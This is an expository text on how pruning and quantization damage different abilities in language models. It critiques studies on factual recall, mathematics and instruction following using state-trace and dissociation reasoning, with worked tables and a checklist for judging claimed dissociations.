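A better test plots the scores of many damaged copies on one task against their scores on the other, without using the dose of damage each copy received. Psychologists call this a state-trace plot. If both tasks depend on a single resource, and more of it never lowers either score, all the points lie on one rising curve, whatever the damage. Correcting for chance or switching to log-odds only stretches an axis, so the curve still rises.

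Suppose the four rows of the noise table come from a model pruned at four levels of sparsity, and a quantized copy scores 97.7% on the easy task and 74.8% on the hard one. A noise of 1.5 would produce the same scores, so the point lies on the curve between the second and third rows. We can tell this without knowing which bit-width matches which sparsity. Now suppose a copy with some attention heads removed scores 97% on the easy task and 60% on the hard one. This point lies well below the curve, where 97% on the easy task goes with about 73% on the hard one. This copy also does better than the third-row copy on the easy task (97% against 93.3%) but worse on the hard one (60% against 69.1%), so different amounts of a single resource cannot explain both copies' scores.

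The assumption that more of the resource never lowers a score may be wrong. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When*, found that heavy pruning could make models refuse requests they should have carried out. Scores on a test made up only of requests that a model should refuse would then rise with damage, while scores on a test of ordinary requests fell. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that a single process can account for two scores that move in opposite directions, if one rises with the process and the other falls. When one score is plotted against the other, all the points then lie on one falling curve.

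Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter criterion that allows for this, which they called reversed association. Two scores must move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Suppose three damaged copies have these scores:

| Copy | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 70% |

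From A to B both scores fall, but from B to C task 1 falls while task 2 rises. If one quantity drives task 1 in a consistent direction, that quantity must either increase steadily from A to B to C or decrease steadily. Task 2 should then also rise or fall steadily, but it falls and then rises. So at least one more quantity is involved, unless more of the single quantity helps a task up to some point and hurts it beyond that.

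Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, point out that the two processes behind a reversed association needn't be independent. Suppose task 1 depends only on process *p*, and task 2 on the sum of *p* and another process *q*, which always equals −*p*². As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the sum goes from 0.16 to 0.25 and back to 0.16. This is a reversed association, even though *p* completely determines *q*. Something similar could happen in a model if damage to one mechanism always strengthened another that competes with it.

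Ashby and Bamber (2022) point out in *State trace analysis* that the plot shows how many quantities vary between conditions but not how many systems there are, because one system can vary in two ways. They add that one rising curve rules out a double dissociation but not a single dissociation. The noise table contains a near-perfect single dissociation, since at a noise of 1 the easy task loses almost nothing and the hard one loses about 14 points.

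Measurement error also moves points off the curve. A score of 70% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so small reversals will happen by chance. Random damage adds more variation. Wang and Bagci found that two runs of the same random damage at the same dose typically gave scores about 12 points apart. If the scores on both tasks shift together, the points move along the curve, but otherwise they scatter around it. With only one run per dose, a point a short distance from the curve is therefore weak evidence of a dissociation.

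### Small weights and hard tasks

An influential early claim that pruning hurts some abilities more than others was about difficulty. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argued that the smallest weights, which engineers tend to treat as disposable, hold knowledge that a model needs for difficult tasks. The name refers to the parts of the genome that biologists once dismissed as useless. To study difficulty without changing the task, they varied one condition at a time:

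| What varied | Easiest version | Hardest version | Model and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data for the task | Most examples | Fewest examples | RoBERTa on language-understanding tests |
| Answer options | 2 | 4 | Vicuna-7B on MMLU |
| Length of the supporting text | A short passage around the answer | No text, so the model must recall the fact | Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 5 | 0 | Vicuna-7B on MMLU |

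On the easier versions, Yin and colleagues could delete roughly the smallest 10 to 15% of weights with little drop in score. When Vicuna-7B was given five solved examples, its score did not fall at up to 14% sparsity, but it did fall at the same sparsity with no examples. Scores fell more steeply on harder versions, and this also held when the weights were pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda. Two comparisons between different tasks showed a similar pattern.

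The resource artifact predicts most of this. The model probably has smaller margins when it gets fewer solved examples or a longer text to search, so any damage would hurt those versions more, even if the small weights did nothing special for difficult questions. To show that hard tasks depend on different weights, Yin and colleagues would have needed a lesion that hurt the easier version more. Quantization was the closest to an exception, because its losses followed no clear pattern across difficulty. But mild quantization sometimes improved scores slightly, so the damage may just have been too small to measure reliably. The version with no supporting text may be a different kind of task as well as a harder one, because it replaces reading with fact recall.

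They measured damage as relative loss, with no correction for chance, which exaggerates the effect of adding answer options. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four, and pruning leaves it with 80% of its above-chance score in both cases. Its scores fall to 66% and 45%. The relative losses are 6% and 10%, so the four-option version looks more fragile even though the model kept the same share of its above-chance score. The bias works the other way in one of the comparisons between tasks. The hardest task was OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions on which Vicuna-13B scored only 36.4% before any damage. Even a fall to guessing would count as a relative loss of just 31%. Wang and Bagci would have excluded this test, because they only use tasks on which the intact model gets at least 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and Vicuna-13B got only 15% of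 the way.

Another result is harder to explain as an artifact of scoring. Yin and colleagues let some pruned models regrow the deleted weights from zero during further training on the task. On harder tasks, these models still did worse than models that had kept the original small weights, even when those weights stayed frozen during the extra training. So the original values of the small weights contributed something on the harder tasks that this amount of training did not restore. This doesn't show that models make no use of those values on easy tasks.

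Later work supports the link between difficulty and fragility more than the special role of small weights. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), removing the smallest weights reduced accuracy much faster in an image-recognition network trained on a hard task than in one trained on an easy task. Because these were separate networks, the comparison can't show whether two abilities within one network rely on different weights. Zhang and Lange fine-tuned four language models after pruning them and found that conventional models tolerated only light pruning before their performance dropped sharply. Pruning caused errors in specific details, such as which device to control, before it caused errors in the general intent of a request. Wang and Bagci provide the most direct evidence against a special role for small weights. They found that random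 noise, which doesn't target particular weights, made short-answer tasks fail in much the same order as pruning did.

### A checklist for claimed dissociations

These questions help in judging a claim that damage has separated two abilities in a language model:

- What did the intact model score on each task, and what would guessing score? If either task started close to its ceiling or to chance, the comparison means little.
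- Do the tasks use the same answer format?
- Does the same task come out as more fragile in points lost, in retention and in log-odds? If the order changes, the claim depends on the scale.
- What do the wrong answers look like? Refusals, blank outputs or the same letter every time suggest that the damage changed how the model responds rather than what it can work out.
- Did the researchers test several doses, with repeated runs for any random damage? At a single dose, an easy task may simply not have started to fail yet.
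- When two kinds of damage leave the model with the same score on one task, do they also leave it with the same score on the other? This is a fairer comparison than matching sparsity or bit-width, which have no common unit.
- Is there a lesion with the opposite effect, large enough to survive measurement error and found without searching through thousands of candidates?

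## Weight pruning and the loss of factual recall

Much of the debate about pruning starts from the claim that it erases facts before it harms a model's ability to use information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models: OPT with 13 and 30 billion weights, LLaMA with 13 and 33 billion, and two versions of Pythia with 12 billion, one of them trained on text without duplicates. They mostly used SparseGPT and did not retrain the models after pruning.

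The tasks differ in where the answer comes from. In the closed-book task, the prompt contains only a question, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the model has to remember the answer. In the open-book task, the prompt also contains a passage that names the author, Jack Higgins, but a model could still ignore the passage and answer from memory. In the overriding task, the passage supports a made-up answer and only that answer counts as correct, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong.

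In the last task, the model learns a rule from examples. The prompt lists 32 labeled sets of four whole numbers between −10 and 10, and the model has to label a new set. In the linear version, the rule multiplies each number by a fixed amount, adds the results and gives one label if the total is above a cutoff and the other if it is below. In two other versions, the rule is a tiny neural network or a decision tree. These rules do not appear in the training text, so the model has to work them out from the prompt.

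For each test, Jin and colleagues looked for the highest sparsity, in steps of 10%, at which the average score of the OPT and LLaMA models stayed within 5% of the intact score. The 5% is relative, so an intact score of 60% could fall to 57%.

| Task | Test | Highest sparsity within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA, with passages | 50% |
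| Open-book | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Overriding | DisentQA | 70% |
| Learning a rule | Linear | 60% |
| Learning a rule | Small neural network | 60% |
| Learning a rule | Decision tree | 70% |

The order was the same with Wanda and for the Pythia models, although the gap between closed-book and open-book TriviaQA was 10 points instead of 20. With Wanda, the limits were 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% for open-book TriviaQA and 50% for the linear rule. For the Pythia models, they were 20%, 30% and 50%.

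Perplexity, the usual measure of damage to a pruned model, would not have revealed the early loss of factual recall. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, and for LLaMA-13B it had risen only from 6.6 to 6.8 at 30% sparsity.

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, made the same complaint about perplexity and built a benchmark, LLM-KICK, to replace it. It tests whether compressed models can recall knowledge from training, use knowledge supplied in the prompt, and follow instructions. The recall tests include FreebaseQA, a set of short factual questions. According to Wang and Bagci, who cite the paper as one side of a disagreement, it found, as Jin and colleagues did, that pruning impaired closed-book recall before in-context abilities.

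### What the graded tasks hold constant

The question-answering tasks are well matched in some ways. Each requires a short written answer, is scored by exact match, and begins with one solved example. Guessing scores close to zero on all of them, so correcting for chance would not change the comparison between closed-book and open-book TriviaQA.

The open-book and closed-book versions are not matched for difficulty. Copying a name from a passage is probably easier than remembering it, so the gap could be a resource artifact, reflecting difficulty rather than separate abilities. The questions also differ, since the open-book version uses only the 881 whose passages fit into the model's input, while the closed-book version uses all 7,993. A fairer test would restrict closed-book recall to facts the model knows very well. Wang and Bagci included one such task, naming the capitals of well-known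 countries, and it was among the last to fail even though it is pure recall.

The 5% criterion is also more lenient for the rule-learning tasks because of chance accuracy. The linear rule has two labels, so guessing scores 50%. If an intact model scores 80%, the criterion lets it fall to 76%, losing 13% of its above-chance score, whereas a closed-book task can lose at most 5%. Under the same standard for both, the pruning limit for the linear rule would probably be below 60%.

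Jin and colleagues considered whether their rule-learning tasks were too easy for pruned models to fail. When they made the linear task harder by using sets of eight numbers instead of four, the highest tolerable sparsity rose from 60% to 80%, which they took as evidence against this explanation. But a harder task should not be more robust to pruning than an easier one, and the increase is probably a floor effect. A model that starts closer to chance, which is 50%, has less accuracy to lose, and one that starts below 52.6% could be reduced to guessing and still be within 5% of its original score. With sets of 16 numbers, even the unpruned models were close to chance, and Jin and colleagues drew no conclusion from that version.

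### A dissociation in one direction

At 60% sparsity, the models score close to normal on the linear task but well below normal on closed-book recall. If "within 5%" counts as normal, this is a single classical dissociation. Recall failed first in all three model families and with both pruning methods. A double dissociation would also need a lesion that impairs the use of information in the prompt but leaves recall intact, and no lesion in the study did that.

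Jin and colleagues propose an explanation based partly on how many weights each ability needs. They suggest that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, while many kinds of in-context learning may use a small set of weights that works for any task. If so, random or general damage would almost always impair factual recall before in-context learning. The natural test would be to find and remove this small set, which should ruin in-context learning but spare recall.

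Earlier work had suggested that feed-forward layers store facts and attention layers process the prompt. Jin and colleagues therefore pruned only the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-13B, or only its attention layers, and tested closed-book TriviaQA and the linear task. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. The two kinds of pruning did about equal harm on the linear task.

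This is not a double dissociation, because the attention lesion didn't hurt in-context learning more than the feed-forward lesion did. The lesions also differed in size. LLaMA-13B has about twice as many weights in its feed-forward layers as in its attention layers, so the feed-forward lesion deleted about 40% of their combined weights and the attention lesion about 20%. In the earlier results, performance on TriviaQA held up at 20% but not at 40%, while performance on the linear task held up at both. The amount of damage may therefore explain the whole pattern without any difference between the two kinds of layer.

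The overriding task gives a better hint that more than one quantity is involved. OPT-30B's score on it improved by 9.7% after pruning. A model has to disregard the true answer to give the made-up one, so forgetting the true answer could help. At 90% sparsity, OPT-30B's perplexity was over 4,000, so it could hardly have answered anything. Its overriding score must therefore rise and then fall as pruning increases. If its closed-book score falls throughout, the two tasks meet Dunn and Kirsner's criterion of reversed association, which is hard to explain with a single quantity. But this argument depends on a gain in one model, and a small amount of damage sometimes improves scores for no clear reason.

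The gain also affects the 70% limit in the table, because that limit is based on an average over four models. If OPT-30B was still 9.7% better at that sparsity and the models started from similar scores, the other three could have lost almost 10% each.

### When knowledge survives and mathematics does not

In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) reported an apparently opposite result. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in several ways and concluded that knowledge largely survives while reasoning, instruction following and performance in other languages decline. They reported that Llama pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda kept 84% of its original performance on knowledge and 40% on reasoning.

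Their knowledge score averages MMLU, ARC (science exams) and tests of common sense, all multiple-choice. The reasoning score averages GSM8K, MATH (harder written mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). They divided each pruned model's score by the intact model's score without correcting for chance.

The effect is largest under 2:4 pruning, a stricter form that deletes two of every four neighboring weights. It also removes 50% of the weights, but with less freedom to keep the important ones. Llama pruned this way with Wanda scored 27.6% on MMLU and 28.8% on the harder ARC exam, where guessing gives about 25%. Its knowledge score was still 61%.

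GPQA distorts the reasoning score in the same direction. Llama pruned to 50% with Wanda scored 23.3% on it, slightly worse than guessing, but because the intact model scored 33.3%, this counted as keeping 70% of its performance. On GSM8K and MATH, the pruned model kept only 25%.

The table shows MMLU scores corrected for chance. The other tests have written answers, so the share of the original score that remains is already a fair measure for them.

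| Model and method, 50% sparsity | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K | MATH | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 79% | 64% | 48% | 28% | 88% |
| Qwen, Wanda | 93% | 90% | 87% | 56% | 84% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 93% | 89% | 86% | 57% | 69% |

The weakness in mathematics remains after the correction, at least on MATH, where the models lost more than on MMLU in every row. On GSM8K, Llama lost more than on MMLU, but Qwen lost about the same on both. Instruction following does not fit the claim well, because Llama lost less on it than on MMLU, while Qwen lost more.

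Pruned models fail GSM8K early, even though each problem states every fact the model needs. This doesn't fit a simple contrast between information in the weights and information in the prompt. Jin and colleagues tested in-context abilities with tasks whose answer is a word or a label, whereas a GSM8K solution has many steps, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Wang and Bagci also found that multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning, unlike the short-answer tasks, which failed in a common order. Pruned models can therefore keep the ability to look something up in the prompt while losing the ability to do a long calculation with it.

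von Rad and colleagues suggest another reason why knowledge exams hold up. Engineers usually judge new pruning methods by perplexity and by tests such as MMLU and ARC, so the methods that became popular are the ones that preserve those scores. If that is right, part of the apparent robustness of knowledge comes from how people selected the lesions.

### Famous facts and obscure ones

Researchers also disagree about which facts disappear. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights and tested the models on PopQA, a set of factual questions divided into three groups by how well known the subject is. The intact models scored about 30 points higher on the best-known subjects than on the others, and this group remained the most accurate until the damage was so severe that accuracy collapsed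 in every group.

In relative terms the order reversed. Under 2:4 pruning and a similar scheme that keeps four of every eight weights, the share of accuracy that survived was 23 to 40 points higher for the most obscure subjects than for the whole dataset, and 4 to 14 points lower for the best-known subjects. Wu and colleagues concluded that compression doesn't preferentially erase rare knowledge.

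Lucky guesses could produce this pattern. Written answers have a low chance level, but not always zero. A model that knows nothing about an obscure person can say "politician" when asked for their occupation and will sometimes be right. Suppose each group has 1,000 questions, and pruning erases exactly half of the facts the model knows but none of its lucky guesses:

| Subjects | Known facts | Lucky guesses | Correct before | Correct after | Share kept |
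|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known | 450 | 30 | 480 | 255 | 53% |
| Obscure | 60 | 60 | 120 | 90 | 75% |

The model lost half of its real knowledge about both groups of subjects, but its knowledge of the obscure group appears to have been spared. Unpruned Llama answered only 26% of PopQA questions correctly, so lucky guesses could easily make up a good part of its correct answers about obscure subjects.

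Wang and Bagci criticize the study for not restricting the comparison to facts the intact model knew. This can't fully explain the result, because Wu and colleagues also measured how many of the originally correct answers became wrong. After light damage, which removed 5% of the layers, 19% of these answers became wrong for the most obscure subjects and 38 to 40% for the other two groups. But this measure also counts lucky guesses as correct answers. Wang and Bagci also object that what matters is how common the answer is in training text, not how famous the subject of the question is. On a second dataset, Wu and colleagues found a less consistent order among the groups.

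Their results also show that average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Under mild compression, including Wanda at 30% sparsity, 22 to 35% of the PopQA answers that had been correct became wrong, even though standard measures suggested little harm. The compressed models must have offset some of these losses by correctly answering questions that the original models got wrong. The 5% criterion of Jin and colleagues counts only the net change, so recall may be less stable than their figures imply, even at sparsities below 30%.

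### Abilities in layers

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, argue that the difference between what survives compression and what is lost lies within abilities, not between them. They compared six models, with about 7 to 70 billion weights, with more than 35 compressed versions, including some pruned to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT. They sorted ten benchmarks into four groups: procedural reasoning, knowledge, social understanding, and staying in character. In each group, coarse skills survived better than fine-grained ones.

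In the knowledge group, broad exam knowledge survived better than detailed knowledge of particular characters, which the study used as a sample of rare facts. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning. This result contradicts Wu and colleagues, but the comparison is looser than theirs because it uses two separate benchmarks, which may also differ in difficulty.

Whether knowledge looks fragile under pruning depends on which abilities it is compared with. Character knowledge was among the more robust abilities in a test of role-play, where the pruned models kept 81 to 88% of their scores for knowing facts about their character, 75% for behaving like the character, and 74% for varied expression.

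Ning and colleagues' clearest numbers come from IFEval, which tests models on instructions that software can check, such as a minimum length. It measures the share of single instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. After 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to 53% on single instructions and from 75% to 39% on whole prompts, keeping 64% of the first score and 53% of the second. Ning and colleagues conclude that compression breaks a model's ability to coordinate several requirements before it erases the ability to recognize single ones.

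The scores for whole prompts can be explained without a separate ability to coordinate instructions. If a prompt contains about 1.5 instructions on average and each one fails independently, the score for whole prompts should be about the score for single instructions raised to the power 1.5. For the intact model, 0.82^1.5 is about 0.74, which is close to the actual score. For the pruned model, the same calculation predicts 38%, and the actual score was 39%. Both scores therefore measure the same skill, which looks more fragile in the score for whole prompts because a prompt fails if any one of its instructions fails.

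Some other losses occur because pruned models give answers in the wrong form. On a test of emotional understanding, pruning reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's usable answers from 169.7 to 108.2, because many of its answers no longer used the required emotion labels. On a programming test, pruning did more harm to a model's first attempt than to its chance of producing a working program at least once in 100 attempts, which suggests that it often made the right answer less likely without removing it.

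### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reported as fragile | Reported as robust | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Recalling facts (written) | Using the prompt (written answers or labels) | Up to 90% |
| von Rad and colleagues | Mathematics, instruction following (mostly written) | Exam knowledge, common sense (multiple-choice) | 50% |
| Wu and colleagues | Facts about famous subjects (written) | Facts about obscure subjects (written) | 30 to 70% |
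| Ning and colleagues | Rare knowledge, meeting all requirements at once | Broad knowledge, single requirements | 50% |

"Knowledge" means something different in almost every row. Recognizing the right answer among four is easier than producing it. Wang and Bagci asked the same questions in both formats and calculated a fragility exponent, a number that says how fast a task's retention falls as the dose rises. Under compression, it was 1.4 times as high for short written answers as for multiple choice. This difference makes exam knowledge look more robust than closed-book recall, even if both depend on the same facts.

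The studies also measure fragility at different points. Jin and colleagues recorded the sparsity at which a task first loses 5%, while von Rad and colleagues recorded how much a task has lost at 50% sparsity. Suppose recall loses 8% at 40% sparsity and 20% at 50%, while mathematics loses 3% at 40% and 60% at 50%. Recall is then more fragile on the first measure and mathematics on the second. The same sparsity also harms some models more than others. At 50% sparsity with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of its above-chance MMLU score, while Qwen-2.5-7B lost only a tenth.

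The weights that SparseGPT and Wanda remove depend on the sample text they use, which by default comes from ordinary web pages. Von Rad and colleagues replaced it with mathematics and science problems, including problems from GSM8K, and pruned Llama-3.1-8B to the same sparsity. The resulting model scored 55% on GSM8K, compared with 36.9% for the model pruned using web pages, and the two did about equally well on the knowledge tests.

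The two damaged copies have similar scores on the knowledge tests but differ by 18 points in mathematics. They can't both lie on the single curve that one shared resource predicts, unless the knowledge tests are much less sensitive to damage. Those tests were not at a ceiling, since the copy pruned with web pages had lost over a third of its above-chance MMLU score. This comparison is better evidence for partly separate weights than the order in which tasks fail under ordinary pruning, but it is not a double dissociation, because neither copy was clearly better at knowledge and worse at mathematics. Von Rad and colleagues also chose which weights to prune using the same kind of problem they later tested, so the result may apply to GSM8K problems more than to reasoning in general.

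## Quantization and which tasks fall first

Quantization spreads its damage over nearly every weight, more evenly than pruning does. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhou, Cao and colleagues tested whether some tasks still fail before others. They quantized ten models from five families in 76 configurations and ran more than 800 evaluations on 11 benchmarks.

They compared plain rounding with three refinements, all of which quantize only the weights. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and, like SparseGPT, adjusts the remaining ones to preserve the layer's output. AWQ first rescales the weights so that those with large inputs lose less precision. SpQR stores a small number of sensitive weights at higher precision.

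Zhou and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into three groups and averaged retention within each. The commonsense group has five multiple-choice tests. The knowledge group has MMLU and closed-book TriviaQA. The reasoning group has GSM8K, two other multi-step tests and ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC science exam questions.

### Four, three and two bits

At 4 bits, the models with 7 to 14 billion weights kept 87 to 99% of their ability, depending on the method. At 2 bits, they kept almost none of it. The task groups differed most at 3 bits, where Llama-3-8B quantized with GPTQ kept 84.7% of its ability on commonsense tasks, 57.9% on knowledge and 59.8% on reasoning. Commonsense held up best at 3 bits in all 25 combinations of model and method.

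Size mattered as well. The table shows retention under GPTQ for five Qwen3 models, which differ in the number of weights.

| Precision and tasks | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, all | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 bits, all | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 3 bits, commonsense | 55.3% | 70.2% | 85.2% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
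| 3 bits, knowledge | 15.5% | 39.0% | 66.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| 3 bits, reasoning | 20.9% | 23.5% | 65.7% | 76.5% | 86.4% |
| 2 bits, all | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

The two smallest models lost a fifth or more of their ability at 4 bits. The damage at a given bit-width also depends on the quantization method. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its ability overall with plain rounding and 91% with SpQR.

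### Knowledge against reasoning: a crossing or noise?

Knowledge and reasoning fell by similar amounts, and which fell further depended on the model. Under plain rounding at 3 bits, Llama-2-7B kept 44.3% of its performance on knowledge and 53.7% on reasoning, while Llama-2-13B kept 77.1% and 61.5%. This resembles a double dissociation, but without a crossover, because the larger model kept more of both abilities. The comparison is also between two different models rather than two damaged copies of the same model.

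Reasoning fell further than knowledge in 15 of the 25 combinations and less far in the other 10. The difference was 2 points or less in all of those 10 except Llama-2-7B under plain rounding. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, but it reports Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B under 3-bit GPTQ in two separate comparisons. The figures differ by 1.6 to 4 points between the two, even though the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks are the same. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning is slightly ahead in one comparison and slightly behind in the other. Most of the 10 cases in which reasoning fell less far are therefore probably noise.

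Copies of the same model give a better test. Six models went through all four methods, which makes 36 pairs of damaged copies. In 34 pairs, the copy that kept more knowledge also kept more reasoning, as a single shared ability predicts. Many of these comparisons were easy, though, because plain rounding did much more damage than SpQR. AWQ and GPTQ did more similar amounts of damage, and they account for both exceptions:

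| Model | Method | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | AWQ | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | GPTQ | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | 83.4% | 73.3% |

The differences in knowledge are too small to count as crossings. But in each model, two copies with nearly equal knowledge scores differ by 7 to 9 points in reasoning, which is hard to explain with a single quantity unless the noise is larger than the repeated figures suggest. The better method for reasoning differs between the two models, so GPTQ doesn't preserve reasoning in general. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, the order in which tasks failed under GPTQ also varied between models.

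### Why the same rounding error hurts tasks unequally

Zhou and colleagues explain the differences with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The signal is the weighted sum of inputs that the original weights would give, and the noise is the change in that sum due to rounding. The SNR is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the average squared signal divided by the average squared noise, so 10 more decibels mean ten times less noise relative to the signal. It splits exactly into three terms:

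SNR = M + S − N.

- M compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding errors. It depends on the bit-width and the method but is identical for every task.
- S is high when a task's inputs are large where the weights are large, which makes the correct sum large.
- N is high when the inputs are large where the rounding errors are large, which makes the noise large.

Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.7 and 0.4. A 3-bit grid with a gap of 0.333 rounds them to 0.667 and 0.333, so the second weight has twice the error of the first. The neuron's inputs are typically 3 and 1 on task A, and 1 and 3 on task B.

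| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sum | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| Sum after rounding | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| M | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| S | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| N | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| SNR in decibels | 23.5 | 18.2 |

Both tasks use the same weights with the same errors, but the sum is off by 7% in task A and 12% in task B because task B depends more on the input whose weight has the larger error.

In the real models, lowering the bit-width mainly reduced M. Quantization methods differed in both M and N, and SpQR did best because its errors were smaller and less aligned with the inputs. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary text, HellaSwag (a commonsense test in which the model picks the most likely ending) and GSM8K. GSM8K had the lowest SNR, mainly because its N was higher.

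Errors also pass from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues approximate this with *R*(next) = *G* × *R* + *Q*, where *R* is the error relative to the signal on entering a layer, *Q* is the error the layer adds, and *G* is the factor by which the layer amplifies or shrinks the error it receives. Beyond the early layers, inherited error made up most of the total. The smaller Qwen3 models kept amplifying it in their middle layers, while the larger ones passed it on almost unchanged or shrank it slightly. Even slight amplification matters, because at a constant *G* of 1.1 an error grows almost sevenfold over 20 layers.

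Whether SNR predicts which of two tasks fails first remains untested. SNR ranked settings in the same order as retention in 98% of comparisons between bit-widths and 87 to 89% of comparisons between methods, but each comparison was within a single task. The low SNR on GSM8K may help explain why reasoning falls before commonsense, but it can't explain why knowledge also falls before commonsense, because the three texts included no knowledge test.

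On this account, the same rounding errors affect every task, but tasks differ in their sensitivity, and which task is more sensitive depends on the errors. Two quantization methods could produce errors of equal size, yet one could do more harm to mathematics because its errors line up with the inputs of mathematical text, while the other does more harm to factual questions because its errors line up with theirs. This could happen even if the tasks used all the same weights, as both kinds of word did in Plaut's reading network.

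An experiment in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It quantized a model with 1.5 billion weights to 3 bits using GPTQ, which uses sample text to decide how to adjust the weights. With Wikipedia text as the sample, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 57.5% on GSM8K. With solutions to mathematics problems as the sample, it scored 71.6% and 75.7%. The result resembles von Rad and colleagues' finding for pruning, and it also leaves open whether protecting mathematical ability harms other abilities. The science questions in GPQA could have shown such harm, but both quantized copies scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

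### Harder mathematics

Liu and colleagues mainly studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and concluded that quantization harms harder tasks more. In their example, they took a model with 32 billion weights, trained to imitate the solutions of the larger DeepSeek-R1, and stored its weights, activations and record of earlier tokens at 4 bits. It lost 4.17 points on AIME (a competition for strong high-school students), 1.40 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K.

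These numbers are weak evidence on their own. The AIME set has 120 problems, so 4.17 points equals five problems, and an 8-bit copy of a smaller model answered five more correctly than the original. The same 32-billion-weight copy lost 6.06 points on GPQA and none on a programming benchmark, although the intact model had scored lower on programming than on AIME.

The pattern is clearer with heavier damage. The table shows scores for three models before and after AWQ reduced their weights to 3 bits.

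| Distilled model | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 21.7% → 3.3% | 84.4% → 48.8% | 84.6% → 65.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 34.2% → 15.0% | 89.6% → 79.2% | 88.8% → 84.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 45.0% → 30.0% | 94.6% → 89.8% | 91.4% → 89.0% |

All three models kept the smallest share of their score on AIME and the largest on GSM8K. But the gap between AIME and MATH-500 depends on how the loss is measured. The 7-billion-weight model lost 15 points on AIME and about 5 on MATH-500, but in log-odds the two losses were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.69.

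The comparison between MATH-500 and GSM8K is more informative, because the intact models scored about the same on both. When damaged, each model lost roughly twice as many points or more on MATH-500 as on GSM8K. A likely reason is that MATH solutions are longer. According to *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025), GSM8K problems take 2 to 8 steps and MATH competition problems generally take 15 or more. If damage causes errors in 2% of steps and any error makes the answer wrong, a 5-step solution is free of these errors 90% of the time and a 15-step solution 74% of the time. The same weakness could then produce both losses, although reasoning models can sometimes catch their own mistakes.

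Li and colleagues also broke the errors on MATH down by its five difficulty levels and reported that the damage rises steadily with difficulty. Their table doesn't show this directly, because it gives each level's share of all errors. In the smallest model, the share from level 5, the hardest, even fell from 31% to 28% under 4-bit AWQ. Combining these shares with the models' overall scores gives a rough estimate of where the new errors came from, assuming that both describe the same runs:

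| Qwen2.5 model | MATH score before and after | Share of new errors at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 24.0% → 8.0% | 10% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 43.7% → 25.6% | 18% |
| 3 billion weights | 63.3% → 56.0% | 33% |
| 7 billion weights | 72.5% → 69.8% | 51% |

The smallest model could solve few level-5 problems to begin with, so it lost mostly easier ones. Half of the largest model's new errors were at level 5. The fragile problems are therefore the ones near the limit of what each model can do. Liu and colleagues found something similar in a 14-billion-weight model, which lost over 2 points at level 5 while its overall score barely changed. The whole test has only 500 problems, so that drop is a handful of answers.

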